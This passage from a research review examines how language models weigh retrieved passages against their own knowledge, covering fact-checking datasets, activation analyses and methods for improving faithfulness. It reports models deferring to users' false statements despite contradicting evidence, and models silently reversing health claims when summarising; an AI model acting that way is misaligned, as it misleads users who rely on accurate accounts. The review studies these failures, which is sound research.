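Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. They trained two versions of each of three models, one on examples with supporting passages and one on examples without. On a test with passages that contradicted the model's knowledge, training with passages raised accuracy from 54.1% to 75.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 60.7% to 72.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The versions trained with passages did worse when they had to answer without one.

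The two findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues compared finished models, whereas Goyal and colleagues followed a single model over time. A model trained with passages could improve, then lose some of that gain, and still finish ahead of one trained without them.

In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (June 2026) studied which passages models learn to follow. They tested Llama and OLMo 2 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on DRUID, ConflictQA and the contradictory passages from Goyal and colleagues. They measured how well each feature of a passage separated the cases where the model followed the passage from those where it didn't. During supervised fine-tuning, models became more likely to follow passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. (This follows the paper's results; its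 abstract lists long passages instead.) Accuracy didn't improve along with this preference, so the models seem to have learned a shortcut.

DPO largely undid these preferences in Llama 3.2 1B but strengthened the preference for similar wording in Llama 3.1 8B. Wangsajaya and colleagues trace the difference to the preference data. When the better answers in the training pairs tended to share a feature, the model came to favour passages with that feature, although the pattern was less consistent on DRUID. This fits the evidence from FaithConflict that the effect of DPO depends on the answers it rewards. The features can't explain the FaithConflict gap, because both documents in a pair have nearly the same length and style.

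Their results also suggest that the drop Goyal and colleagues found isn't inevitable. On the two datasets with contradictory passages, Llama 3.2 1B gave the passage's answer about 80% to 90% of the time throughout both SFT and DPO. The model, training data and prompt all differed from those in the earlier study, so it isn't clear which explains the different result.

### Should a model pass on dangerous claims?

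A developer might want a model to refuse to repeat the claim that infants should sleep on their stomachs. Zahraei and colleagues answer that their criticism applies only when a user asks the model to report what a source says. They agree that the model should intervene if a user asks whether to drink bleach. They also count a summary with a separate warning as faithful, so a model can pass their test without endorsing the source.

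This is a good answer for silent reversals, which protect nobody from the document and misinform anyone who needs to know what it contains, such as a moderator or a doctor. It is weaker for refusals, which can be unhelpful but don't misrepresent the source. Refusals and reversals count the same in the faithfulness gap.

Developers' published rules are only a partial guide to what they intend. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version allowed models to transform any text a user supplied, including information hazards and sensitive personal data, unless it contained sexual content involving minors. Those rules would seem to allow summarising a false health claim, so OpenAI probably didn't intend GPT-4o's reversals. OpenAI's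 rules don't apply to Claude, and Anthropic may well have intended Claude's refusals.

Using a language model as the judge is a smaller concern. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes marked a faithful answer as wrong because its advice was dangerous, and Qwen could have made the same mistake here. To check, five people labelled 100 summaries without seeing Qwen's labels. Their majority label matched Qwen's on whether the summary was faithful in all 100 cases, and on its exact kind in 99. The sample is small and comes from a single model's outputs. The agreement also shows only that Qwen applied the rules as people did, not whether "according to the document" should count as a failure.

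The artificial documents are a more serious limitation. To address this, the researchers tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. With the basic prompt, the models were unfaithful to between 37.2% and 45.7% of them. But the posts have no confirming versions, so these rates can't show how much of the unfaithfulness came from disagreement. More than half of each model's failures were hedges, and the rules would probably count writing that someone on Reddit "claims" something as a hedge, even though it fairly describes a post.

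Silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses. With no system prompt in either case, GPT-4o had reversed 14.8% of the opposing safety templates but reversed none of the posts. Some of the difference may come from the topic, since most of those templates were about social groups. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the posts make their claims less forcefully, which leads models to soften the claims instead of inverting them. Reasoning step by step also had the opposite effect from before, making all seven models more faithful to the posts and lowering the average rate of unfaithful summaries from 40.9% to 30.5%.

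## Geographic, political and scientific claims compared

A model may follow its evidence more closely on some subjects than on others. DRUID, a collection of fact-checked claims and web passages, covers several subjects, but Hagström and colleagues break down its ACU scores by model and stance rather than by the source of the claim. They suggest studying differences between subjects in future work. Findings about particular subjects come from DRUID's labels, a study of activity inside four small models, and separate tests on geographic, political and scientific questions.

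### Three parts of DRUID

Territorial disputes make up the BorderLines part of DRUID. Most of the PolitiFact claims concern American politics, and the Science Feedback group includes claims from its sister sites on climate and health. The table gives all seven sources for comparison:

| Source | Claims | Claim-passage pairs | Annotator agreement | Claims with passages both for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
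| BorderLines | 224 | 990 | 0.53 | 41 (18%) |
| PolitiFact | 220 | 931 | 0.74 | 70 (32%) |
| Science Feedback group | 220 | 913 | 0.64 | 77 (35%) |
| Check Your Fact | 220 | 890 | 0.77 | 112 (51%) |
| Factly | 180 | 739 | 0.80 | 65 (36%) |
| Fact Crescendo Sri Lanka | 156 | 598 | 0.75 | 61 (39%) |
| FactCheckNI | 109 | 429 | 0.50 | 25 (23%) |

BorderLines, a collection of territorial disputes, surprisingly has the smallest share of claims with passages on both sides. It has about 4.4 passages per claim, slightly more than PolitiFact or the science sites, so the number of passages doesn't explain this. A more likely reason is that many pages describe a dispute without settling it, and the annotators labelled those pages insufficient. That would also help explain the low agreement, since people can easily differ on whether such a page leans towards one side. FactCheckNI also has low agreement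 and few two-sided claims. The published stance counts can't confirm this explanation because they cover only the whole dataset.

Low agreement complicates comparisons of faithfulness, because models could look less faithful on territorial disputes than on politics even if they used the evidence equally well.

### Why a disputed border may have no plain verdict

One BorderLines claim is that Sapodilla Cay is a territory of Guatemala. The accompanying passage describes a case that Belize brought against Honduras in November 2022 over a group of islands in the Gulf of Honduras. Guatemala also claims the islands and had asked the court for permission to intervene. Belize argued that the islands had been part of its territory since the early nineteenth century. The passage mentions claims by all three countries but doesn't indicate which is right.

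The claim is also ambiguous. "A territory of Guatemala" could mean that Guatemala governs the islands, that it has legal title to them, or that it regards them as its own. The passage supports only the last of these. A dataset's verdict can be based on one meaning, such as which country is in control, but the model cannot determine from the claim's wording which meaning applies. A court ruling could also change the answer on legal title without changing who governs the islands.

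DRUID's annotators labelled the passage insufficient and neutral, so a faithful answer is "none". Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities moved only partly in that direction:

| Answer | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| False | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| True | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The model's top answer changed from "false" to "none" by a narrow margin, and the probability of "true" nearly doubled. Llama may have treated Guatemala's claim to the islands as some evidence that they belong to Guatemala. Under DRUID's labelling rules, a report that someone has made a claim is no reason to believe the claim. ACU still gives this example a positive score because the large fall in "false" and the rise in "none" outweigh the rise in "true".

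PolitiFact and Science Feedback claims can also be ambiguous, but each comes with a fact-checker's article explaining the verdict. BorderLines is a research dataset, so its claims have no such article.

### What evidence changes inside a model

*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, January 2026) is the only study here that analyses the three subsets separately. It examines models' internal activity instead of their answers, using four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B.

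A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Earlier researchers had found that these numbers differ in a fairly regular way between true and false statements. Adarsh and colleagues measured how adding a passage changes that difference:

1. They told the model to write a response supporting a statement and, in a separate prompt, a response refuting it. They did this both with and without a passage, which made four prompts per statement.
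2. They recorded the activations in each layer just before the model wrote its first token.
3. They used the dataset's labels to decide which response was true. If the statement was false, the refuting response counted as the true one.
4. They subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true response. The result is the truth vector.

A vector has a direction and a length. If v₀ is the truth vector without the passage and v₁ the truth vector with it, the two measures are:

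- Change in direction: θ = arccos[(v₁ · v₀) / (|v₁| |v₀|)], the angle between the two vectors
- Relative length: |v₁| / |v₀|

For example, a two-dimensional vector that changes from (2, 0) to (2, 2) turns by 45 degrees and has a relative length of 1.41. A relative length above 1 means the passage moved the true and false responses further apart inside the model. Real truth vectors have from 2,048 dimensions in SmolLM to 5,120 in Mistral.

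In the early layers, the vectors with and without a passage were almost at right angles. The angle became much smaller in the middle layers, reaching its minimum near layer 15 in Llama and Mistral and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. It then mostly stayed level, but rose again in Llama, Mistral and Qwen for two of the eight datasets tested: PolitiFact and a set of ConflictQA passages written to contradict what a model had learned.

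The researchers also compared each relevant passage with several kinds of irrelevant text. The most useful comparison is with a passage taken from another claim in the same subset, because it has a similar style. These are the results for the final layer:

| | BorderLines | PolitiFact | Science Feedback | ConflictQA, contradicting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relative length with the relevant passage** | | | | |
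| Llama | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Mistral | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Qwen | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| SmolLM | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| **Extra turn from the relevant passage, compared with one from another claim** | | | | |
| Llama | 5.3° | 13.5° | 4.0° | 13.0° |
| Mistral | 1.1° | 18.5° | 5.5° | 12.5° |
| Qwen | −12.8° | −2.5° | 2.0° | −0.8° |
| SmolLM | −3.4° | 0.4° | 0.6° | 2.0° |

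For PolitiFact's political claims, a relevant passage turned the truth vector in Llama and Mistral 13 to 19 degrees further than an unrelated one. This difference was about as large as the one for contradicting ConflictQA passages in Llama, and larger in Mistral. The result was similar whether the unrelated text was random letters, random words, nonsense sentences or random Wikipedia text, and it remained significant after a strict correction for 160 tests. The differences for BorderLines and Science Feedback were smaller and less consistent.

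Adarsh and colleagues suggest that the late-layer rise in the angle may reflect continued processing of evidence that conflicts with the model's memory. This is plausible for Llama and Mistral, but the researchers analysed the PolitiFact passages as one group. A direct test would separate passages that contradict a model's prior answer from those that agree with it. The angle also rose in Qwen's late layers, but unrelated PolitiFact passages turned the vector slightly more than relevant ones, so the rise could be a response to added text in general.

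Vector length gives a different ranking. BorderLines is the only one of the three subsets in which passages lengthened the vector in all four models. But Llama's figure of 1.18 is poor evidence that it was using the relevant passage, because its vector was about 0.19 longer, on the same scale, when the passage came from another territorial dispute. By this measure, the two smaller models did respond more strongly to the relevant BorderLines passages.

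### Why these measurements don't show obedience

The prompts specified which answer to write, so even a model that would normally reject a passage had to produce one response for the claim and one against it. The resulting truth vector can't show which answer the model would have given without that instruction, so it doesn't measure faithfulness.

The researchers found that changes in the vectors' angle correlated only weakly with changes in the probabilities of "true" and "false". Changes in length had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle layers for some datasets, but not consistently. A large change in angle may mean that a passage strongly affected the model, but it does not show whether the model accepted the passage.

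There is some evidence that truth directions influence what models write. When the researchers pushed activations along an average truth direction, Llama, Mistral and SmolLM nearly always switched their answers, while Qwen did so less reliably. But these pushes were often strong, and the smaller changes caused by a passage may not have the same effect.

The analysis also leaves out statements for which a model didn't follow all four instructions. With a passage present, Llama gave the requested answer for 94.5% of the Science Feedback items, 72.5% of the BorderLines items and 50.2% of the PolitiFact items. Its striking PolitiFact result therefore comes from at most about half of that subset. Mistral's PolitiFact result is less affected by this exclusion, because it gave the requested answer for 76.6% of the items. Qwen's lowest rate was 53.9%, on the Science Feedback items.

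The science subset is also smaller than DRUID's, with 618 items instead of 913. The researchers may have left out the claims from Climate Feedback and Health Feedback, in which case the results are weak evidence about climate or medical claims.

### Geography

The BorderLines claims in DRUID come from a larger dataset of 726 questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2024) used it in *This Land is {Your, My} Land* to study whether models answer differently in different languages. In one example, a model assigned a territory to Spain when asked in English or Spanish, but to Morocco when asked in Arabic. The researchers call this geopolitical bias and measured it separately from whether models recalled the facts and whether their answers were consistent.

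A model's prior answer can depend on the language of the question. A passage supporting Morocco's claim would contradict the model's answer in Spanish, creating a context-memory conflict, but agree with its answer in Arabic. DRUID can't be used to measure this difference because it is only in English.

Most questions about places have clearer answers than disputed borders do. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, tested models on three neighbourhoods using open map and population data. Software calculated facts such as the number of residents and shops within walking distance and gave them to the models in a short brief. The models were told to rely on the brief first and not to contradict it.

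Each conversation had three questions. The first two asked about the neighbourhood, and the third included a false statement that the brief contradicted:

| | What the brief contained | The user's false statement | Average resistance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Side, Chicago | 119 shops and other places of interest, with no supermarket or grocery store | Supermarkets are within an easy walk | 65% |
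| Near Le Marais, Paris | About 26,800 residents per square kilometre | This is one of the city's calmer, lower-density areas | 43% |
| Old Quarter, Hanoi | About 40,500 residents per square kilometre | Hardly anyone lives here away from the shops | 14% |

A response scored 1 if it rejected the false statement and cited the brief; 0.5 if it hedged, contradicted itself or corrected the statement without using the brief; and 0 if it accepted the statement. Perez ran each conversation ten times with 16 model configurations, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, to Gemma 4 12B, released in June 2026.

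Model family mattered more than size. Gemma 4 12B scored 22.5 or 23 out of 30 points across the three cities, depending on whether it reasoned step by step first, while Gemma 3 12B, which is the same size, scored 4. The Qwen3 models scored between 10 and 20.5, and even the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, beat every Llama and Gemma 3 model. Reasoning helped the two smallest Qwen3 models but lowered the score of the largest from 20.5 to 17.5.

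Much of the failure in the Hanoi and Chicago cases looks like deference to the user, because the models could read and use the evidence until the user contradicted it. Most models that had described the Hanoi area's density correctly in their first two answers accepted the false statement every time the user made it. Llama 3.1 8B similarly reported that the Chicago brief listed no supermarket, then accepted the user's supermarkets in eight of ten runs. Perez instead describes the Hanoi result as a model's prior knowledge overriding its evidence, and the area does have a reputation for shops and tourism.

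The brief also made the Hanoi statement easier to defend by warning that resident numbers can be very low in commercial districts. Several models presented this general warning as a fact about the Old Quarter and described its 7,131 residents as few. The Chicago task only required finding that the list contained no supermarket, while the Hanoi task required interpreting a density figure and rejecting a misleading use of the warning.

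Each city had only one neighbourhood and one false statement, so the differences could come from the wording as easily as from the places. The scores also depend on labels from a language model, Claude Fable 5.1. Its agreement with a human annotator on individual statements (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69 overall but 0.62 for the question with the false statement. Occasional labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

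### Politics

PolitiFact claims also appear in RAGuard, a test of whether poor evidence makes fact-checking worse. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected 2,648 claims made by US presidential candidates between 2000 and 2024. Almost exactly half of the claims are true. For evidence, the researchers searched Reddit and gathered 16,331 documents averaging 161 words.

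They labelled the documents by their effect on GPT-4, which judged each claim using only one document. A document counted as "supporting" if the model's verdict was right and "misleading" if it was wrong. A post that refutes a false claim would count as supporting, because it supports the correct verdict. Of all the documents, 16.4% were supporting, 11.1% misleading and 72.5% unrelated.

Without any documents, accuracy ranged from 57% for OLMo 1B to 75% for Claude 3.5, with GPT-4o at 67% and o4-mini at 64%. All eight models did worse when given potentially misleading documents. Human annotators did better than the models on the same kind of material.

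RAGuard's results are good evidence that political discussions on Reddit can lead models to wrong verdicts. They don't show that the models were unfaithful to the evidence, because RAGuard scores answers against PolitiFact's verdicts, and a model that followed a misleading post too readily would lose accuracy. Many of the misleading posts also have no clear stance in DRUID's sense, because they present facts selectively without stating anything false.

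How the researchers chose the misleading documents also makes models look worse. GPT-4 had given the wrong verdict with every one of them, so a model that always answered as GPT-4 did would score zero on a test using only these documents. They weren't selected for their ability to mislead people, so the comparison with human annotators is less even than it seems. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to find weaknesses specific to language models.

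RAGuard and the PolitiFact part of DRUID use claims from the same website but very different evidence. Many of DRUID's passages come from fact-checkers, who state a conclusion and explain it, whereas RAGuard has only Reddit posts. A model could do well on one and badly on the other even though its knowledge of politics is the same, so results for "political claims" depend heavily on where the evidence comes from.

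Newer products seem to handle at least some political falsehoods well. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

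This August 2026 test is closer to ordinary use than RAGuard, but it too measures correctness rather than faithfulness. The testers controlled the questions but not the pages each system read. A chatbot could give a good answer because it rejected a propaganda page, because it found a reliable article, or because it had learned in training that the story was false. The weaker results for search summaries could come from the model, the pages it received or the way the product uses them.

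### Science and medicine

The altered clinical trials that Mo and colleagues used give partial evidence of how models treat medical claims. Models mostly reported the trials' results without question, but the prompts didn't make clear whether to judge the trials or only describe them.

Sun, Shang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between subjects for one model, Llama3-8B, which corrected far more of its steady wrong answers about health claims than about the more general claims in the main test. But the health claims came from a different dataset, possibly with clearer evidence, so the subject may not be the reason for the difference.

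The subject can also affect whether a model will repeat a claim. The FaithConflict summaries showed almost no faithfulness gap on contested political and scientific questions, but they did show one on false health claims. "Science" covers both open research questions and false statements about vaccines, and models may treat these very differently. Science Feedback's fact-checks deal mainly with misinformation, so results based on them may not apply when a scientist asks about conflicting papers.

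### What a fair comparison would need

If researchers calculated separate ACU scores for the three DRUID subsets and PolitiFact had the highest, at least four other differences between the subsets could explain the result.

The passages Adarsh and colleagues used averaged 154 words for BorderLines, 115 for PolitiFact and 129 for Science Feedback. Llama was less faithful to long refuting passages in DRUID as a whole, so the longer BorderLines passages could lower its score on geography. PolitiFact's passages were also slightly easier to read, with a Flesch reading-ease score of 47.7, compared with 41.3 for BorderLines and 39.6 for Science Feedback.

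The balance of verdicts matters because models may favour one answer. If 80% of the passages on one subject refute their claims, a model that always answers "false" regardless of the evidence will agree with 80% of them, but it will agree with only half on a subject where the verdicts are evenly split. DRUID's verdicts are only roughly balanced, so this could affect models' scores on it.

Verdicts also mean different things on different sites. DRUID counts a claim as false if a science site called it "misleading" or "flawed reasoning", but counts a PolitiFact claim as false only if PolitiFact called it "false". A false political claim in DRUID is therefore more likely to be plainly untrue, while a false scientific claim may misuse a real finding. Such misuse is harder to detect from a short passage than a wrong number.

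The sources also differ in style. Llama and Pythia followed refuting passages from fact-checking sites more closely than other refuting passages. Web searches for PolitiFact and Science Feedback claims are likely to find fact-checks, since at least one exists for every claim. A search about a remote island is more likely to find an encyclopedia entry, a court document or a government statement. A lower score for BorderLines could therefore reflect a lack of fact-checks rather than difficulty with geography.

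Prior knowledge may be the hardest difference to control for. Accurate evidence will rarely contradict a model that knows a subject well, so the model's answers will agree with that evidence whether or not it uses it. Accuracy without evidence gives some idea of how much a model knows, but it also depends on the balance of verdicts in the dataset. Models got 57% to 75% of RAGuard's political claims right without documents, where guessing would get about half. Their claim-only accuracy on Climate-FEVER was higher, but always giving the same answer would also score higher there. On BorderLines, accuracy without evidence would also depend on the language of the question.

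A fair comparison would use only passages that contradict a model's prior answer, give the same prompt for every subject, and match the passages for length, stance and type of source. DRUID is rather small for this. If the PolitiFact subset resembles the whole dataset, only about 450 of its 931 passages clearly support or refute a claim, and about 110 of those contradict Llama's prior answer. Llama gave up its prior answer in at least 76% of all such conflicts. At rates near that level, with about 110 conflicts in each subset, two subjects would have to differ by more than roughly 11 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The real threshold would be higher, because several passages can concern the same claim and matching would remove some of them.

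The larger version, DRUID+, has 503 BorderLines claims, 300 from PolitiFact and 293 from the science sites, with many more passages for each. Researchers would first have to label the stance of those passages, and for BorderLines they would probably also need clearer rules for passages that report a territorial claim without settling it.

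## Methods that make models follow evidence, and what they cost

Researchers have tried to make models use retrieved evidence more reliably by rewording prompts, changing how a model picks its next word, switching off parts of the network, and retraining the model. Most groups tested their method only on the problem it was built for. A method that makes a model follow passages that contradict it can score very well on such a test, but it may also make the model follow passages that are false or irrelevant.

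### A common test

*CUB*, short for Context Utilisation Benchmark, compares seven techniques on the same passages. The researchers tested 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. They used three datasets, each with three kinds of passage:

| | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | A true fact | A false version of it | A fact about something else |
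| Natural Questions | The Wikipedia paragraph with the answer | The same paragraph with a wrong answer swapped in | Another paragraph from the same page |
| DRUID | A passage whose stance matches the fact-checker's verdict | A passage whose stance doesn't match it | A passage unrelated to the claim |

The main score is binary context utilisation (BCU). For gold and conflicting passages, the model scores 1 if it gives the passage's answer and 0 otherwise. For irrelevant passages, it scores 1 if it repeats the answer it gave with no passage, even if that answer was wrong. The researchers also published each model's accuracy against the true answers, so readers can check whether higher BCU came with higher accuracy.

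Of the 2,479 passages in DRUID's "conflicting" group, 2,077 are insufficient to settle the claim, so the answer that scores 1 for them is "none". Only 402 clearly support or refute a claim in a way that contradicts the verdict. The grouping also doesn't account for the model's prior answer, so many of these passages may not contradict the model's memory.

The techniques work as follows:

- Tuned prompt: the researchers wrote about 12 prompts per dataset and kept the one that worked best for each model on 198 practice items.
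- Multi-agent: the model first judges whether the passage is relevant. If it isn't, the model's answer without the passage stands. If it is, the model answers from the passage, checks that answer for faithfulness and revises it if necessary.
- ACD and COIECD: the model calculates the probabilities of the next word with and without the passage, and software combines them. ACD weights the two according to how uncertain each is, while COIECD tries to detect conflicts and step in only there.
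- PH3: software switches off selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. One version switches off heads that favour memory, and the other switches off heads that favour the passage.
- Fine-tuning: the model trains on relevant passages, including some false ones, and learns to follow them. With irrelevant or missing passages, it learns to give its own answer.

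One model that the researchers tested with every technique is the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B. Its BCU scores, as percentages, were:

| | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | NQ, gold | NQ, conflicting | NQ, irrelevant | DRUID, gold | DRUID, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 25.9 | 84.5 | 76.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 | 87.8 | 57.1 |
| Tuned prompt | 98.6 | 35.3 | 75.8 | 66.7 | 29.1 | 87.8 | 57.1 |
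| Multi-agent | 11.6 | 100.0 | 66.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| ACD | 11.5 | 96.9 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 44.6 | 76.2 | 57.6 |
| COIECD | 9.1 | 90.6 | 76.2 | 60.1 | 40.8 | 76.4 | 56.5 |
| PH3, favouring the passage | 84.0 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 26.9 | 86.9 | 54.7 |
| PH3, favouring memory | 27.6 | 82.8 | 76.4 | 66.1 | 30.9 | 3.1 | 81.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.3 | 81.0 | 59.6 | 52.7 | 48.1 | 96.4 | 13.2 |

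The tuned prompt and PH3 made the two largest gains on CounterFact's conflicting passages, but both had large losses on its irrelevant passages. Neither technique helped much with conflicting passages in Natural Questions. Averaged over the models, no technique changed the overall score on Natural Questions or DRUID by much.

The highest DRUID score in the last column is misleading. With PH3 favouring memory, Qwen scored 81.4% on conflicting passages but 3.1% on gold ones, and its answers matched the fact-checkers' verdicts only 2.7% of the time. It apparently answered "none" to almost everything, which is the expected answer for about 84% of the conflicting group.

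### Prompts

On CounterFact, the tuned prompt made GPT-4.1 follow false statements 95.6% of the time, up from 25.7%. The model's accuracy on the same items fell from 72.7% to 4.4%, so the prompt would do harm in most applications.

The size of the gain is also partly due to a weak starting point. For most models, the default CounterFact prompt was only a sentence to complete, whereas the prompts for the other two datasets included instructions and examples. *CUB* raises the possibility that some techniques only make up for a poor prompt. Tuning can also lower scores. The prompt chosen for GPT-4.1 mini on DRUID did so on all three kinds of passage, including a drop from 96.6% to 82.9% on gold ones. Strict prompts had similarly mixed effects when models summarised documents that conflicted with their prior knowledge.

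The multi-agent technique had the opposite effect on CounterFact, raising Qwen's accuracy with false statements from 42.0% to 85.5%, apparently by accident. The instructions were to judge only whether the passage was relevant and to ignore prior knowledge, but models tended to label statements irrelevant because they judged them untrue. Qwen judged only 11% of the false statements relevant. The same step lowered Qwen's score by 10 points on gold passages in Natural Questions and by 29 on gold passages in DRUID. GPT-4.1 lost only about 2 points on Natural Questions and none on DRUID, so a stronger model seems to make fewer of these mistakes.

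### Comparing the model's own facts with the passage

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, propose a more elaborate sequence of prompts, which needs no retraining:

1. The model lists the knowledge it would need to answer the question.
2. It writes a short passage from memory using that list, then extracts separate facts from it.
3. Software splits the retrieved text into chunks and picks those closest in meaning to the model's facts.
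4. The model answers from these chunks and judges whether that answer is reliable and complete.
5. If it isn't, the model adds more of the retrieved text and answers again, reasoning step by step.

For the FaithEval question about why a tree branch floats, the model would first write down what it learned in training about density and buoyancy. It would then use those facts to find the part of the passage that explains floating, which contains the invented explanation about magnetism.

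The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. On FaithEval, the method raised Llama's score from 63.3% to 79.8% and Mistral's from 61.9% to 81.7%. On the reading test SQuAD, Llama's score rose from 69.5% to 86.3% when facts in the passages were altered, and from 95.2% to 96.6% when they were not. Zhang and colleagues report that the method consistently beat its competitors, but with Qwen another method did better on two of the four datasets.

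However, FaithEval and the altered datasets count the passage's answer as correct even when it is false. The method compares the passage with the model's own facts, but in the published results, a model scores higher by using that comparison to follow the passage more closely. The comparison could in principle help a model reject a false passage, but testing this would require scoring against the true answers.

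When the researchers replaced the whole procedure with a plain instruction to reason step by step, Llama averaged 64.8% over the four datasets, compared with 67.0% with no technique. They explain that the instruction made the model less likely to accept passages that contradicted it. A user would probably want some of that resistance when the passages are false.

The paper is more useful on the cost of older methods. Its researchers separated two kinds of error on the altered passages. In one, the model keeps to its memory, and in the other it takes a wrong answer from the text:

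| | MuSiQue, kept to memory | MuSiQue, misread the text | SQuAD, kept to memory | SQuAD, misread the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Prompting for faithfulness | 9% | 6.4% | 9% | 14.1% |
| Decoding for faithfulness | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9% | 16.4% |

On SQuAD, the prompt left the total number of errors almost unchanged, and the decoding method increased the total on both datasets. Making a model rely less on its memory doesn't ensure that it finds the right part of the passage, so these methods can fail even when judged only on whether the model follows the evidence.

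### Adding text to the passage

Some methods try to help the model process evidence better by inserting extra text into it. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (October 2026) tested five kinds of insertion: blank space, a repeated sentence, a paraphrase, an explanation by the model itself, and an explanation by a stronger model, GPT-5.4 Mini. They inserted each kind after every sentence of the passage in turn, and tested seven open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. The datasets were MedQA (medical exam questions), part of MMLU (a general-knowledge test), and DRUID without its insufficient passages.

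An insertion can correct some answers and spoil others, so the change in accuracy is the share corrected minus the share spoiled. Inserting blank space raised OLMo 2 1B's accuracy on MedQA from 21.2% to 24.7%, a gain of 3.5 points. It corrected 18.8% of the model's answers and spoiled 15.3%, so it seems to have changed which questions the model got right more than it improved the model's reading.

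Yu and colleagues used a sign-randomisation test to tell the two apart. They measured how much each insertion raised or lowered the probability of the right answer, on a logarithmic scale. They then kept the size of each change, chose its direction at random, and counted the corrected and spoiled answers again. Repeating this 1,000 times gave the range of results to expect if the changes had no consistent direction. A method passed if it corrected more answers than this range allows without also spoiling more.

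Explanations by the stronger model raised accuracy on MedQA for six of the seven models but passed the test for only three, the same number as on DRUID. The test is strict enough that Gemma 3 4B failed it on MedQA even though these explanations raised its accuracy from 45.7% to 55.0%. They corrected 14.1% of its answers but spoiled 4.7%, more than random movements would have. A user who cared only about total accuracy would reasonably accept that. Blank space passed for the same model on both datasets, though it raised accuracy on MedQA by less than one point.

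None of these insertions checks whether the passage is true. The model that wrote the explanations received only the passage, not the question, so its explanation of a false sentence would probably elaborate on the error.

### Decoding and attention heads

Suppose a model is almost certain that the White Stripes came from Detroit, and reads a passage that says Bristol. If the model is unsure of the answer after reading the passage, ACD gives more weight to the probabilities it calculated without the passage, so it will probably answer "Detroit". If instead the model had only a vague idea beforehand and the passage makes it almost certain of Bristol, it answers "Bristol". On CounterFact, ACD raised Qwen's accuracy with false statements from 42.0% to 85.1%, about the same as the multi-agent technique. ACD barely reduced accuracy on gold passages in Natural Questions, but reduced it by about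 12 points on those in DRUID.

ACD is closer to judgement than a prompt that tells the model to follow the passage, because it lets the model keep an answer it remembers confidently. But it relies on confident answers usually being correct. CounterFact favours ACD because researchers built the dataset from facts that models tend to know. On Natural Questions, where Qwen knew less, ACD raised accuracy with altered passages only from 19.8% to 25.0%.

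Mixing two sets of probabilities can also produce an answer that neither source supports. In one example from *CUB*, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B was given the false sentence about Bristol. With COIECD switched on, it answered "Michigan", although its prior answer was "Detroit".

PH3 switches off selected attention heads in the network. When the researchers switched off the heads that favour memory, Qwen followed false CounterFact statements more often, 84.0% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 12.5%. They had to choose the heads separately for each model and dataset. Switching off the heads chosen for Natural Questions made little difference on that dataset, which suggests that a clear effect on single sentences is poor evidence of the effect on longer text.

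The scores for irrelevant passages can also be misleading. In Natural Questions, 244 of the supposedly irrelevant passages led at least five of nine models to switch to the correct answer, so some of these passages probably contain it. BCU penalizes a model for using such a passage to correct itself, and would reward a technique that made the model ignore it.

### Trusting the more stable source

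Sun, Shang and colleagues also propose a way to choose between memory and evidence, alongside PAVE, their test of persistence and correction. It samples a model repeatedly and prefers the source that gives steadier results. The model judges the claim five times without evidence and five times with it, and software records the probability p of "true" each time. The uncertainty of a single judgement is its entropy:

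H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. The instability of each set of five is its Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(average of the five probabilities) − average of the five entropies

JSD is 0 if all five probabilities are the same. The software then calculates Δ = JSD(memory) − JSD(evidence). If Δ is at or below a threshold, it keeps the prior answer. Otherwise it uses the answer based on the evidence. The researchers set the threshold between −0.08 and −0.06 using separate claims.

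Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 in all five runs without evidence. With evidence, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. Their average, 0.62, has an entropy of 0.96, and the five separate entropies average 0.57. JSD with evidence is the difference, 0.39. JSD without evidence is 0, so Δ is −0.39 and the software keeps the prior answer.

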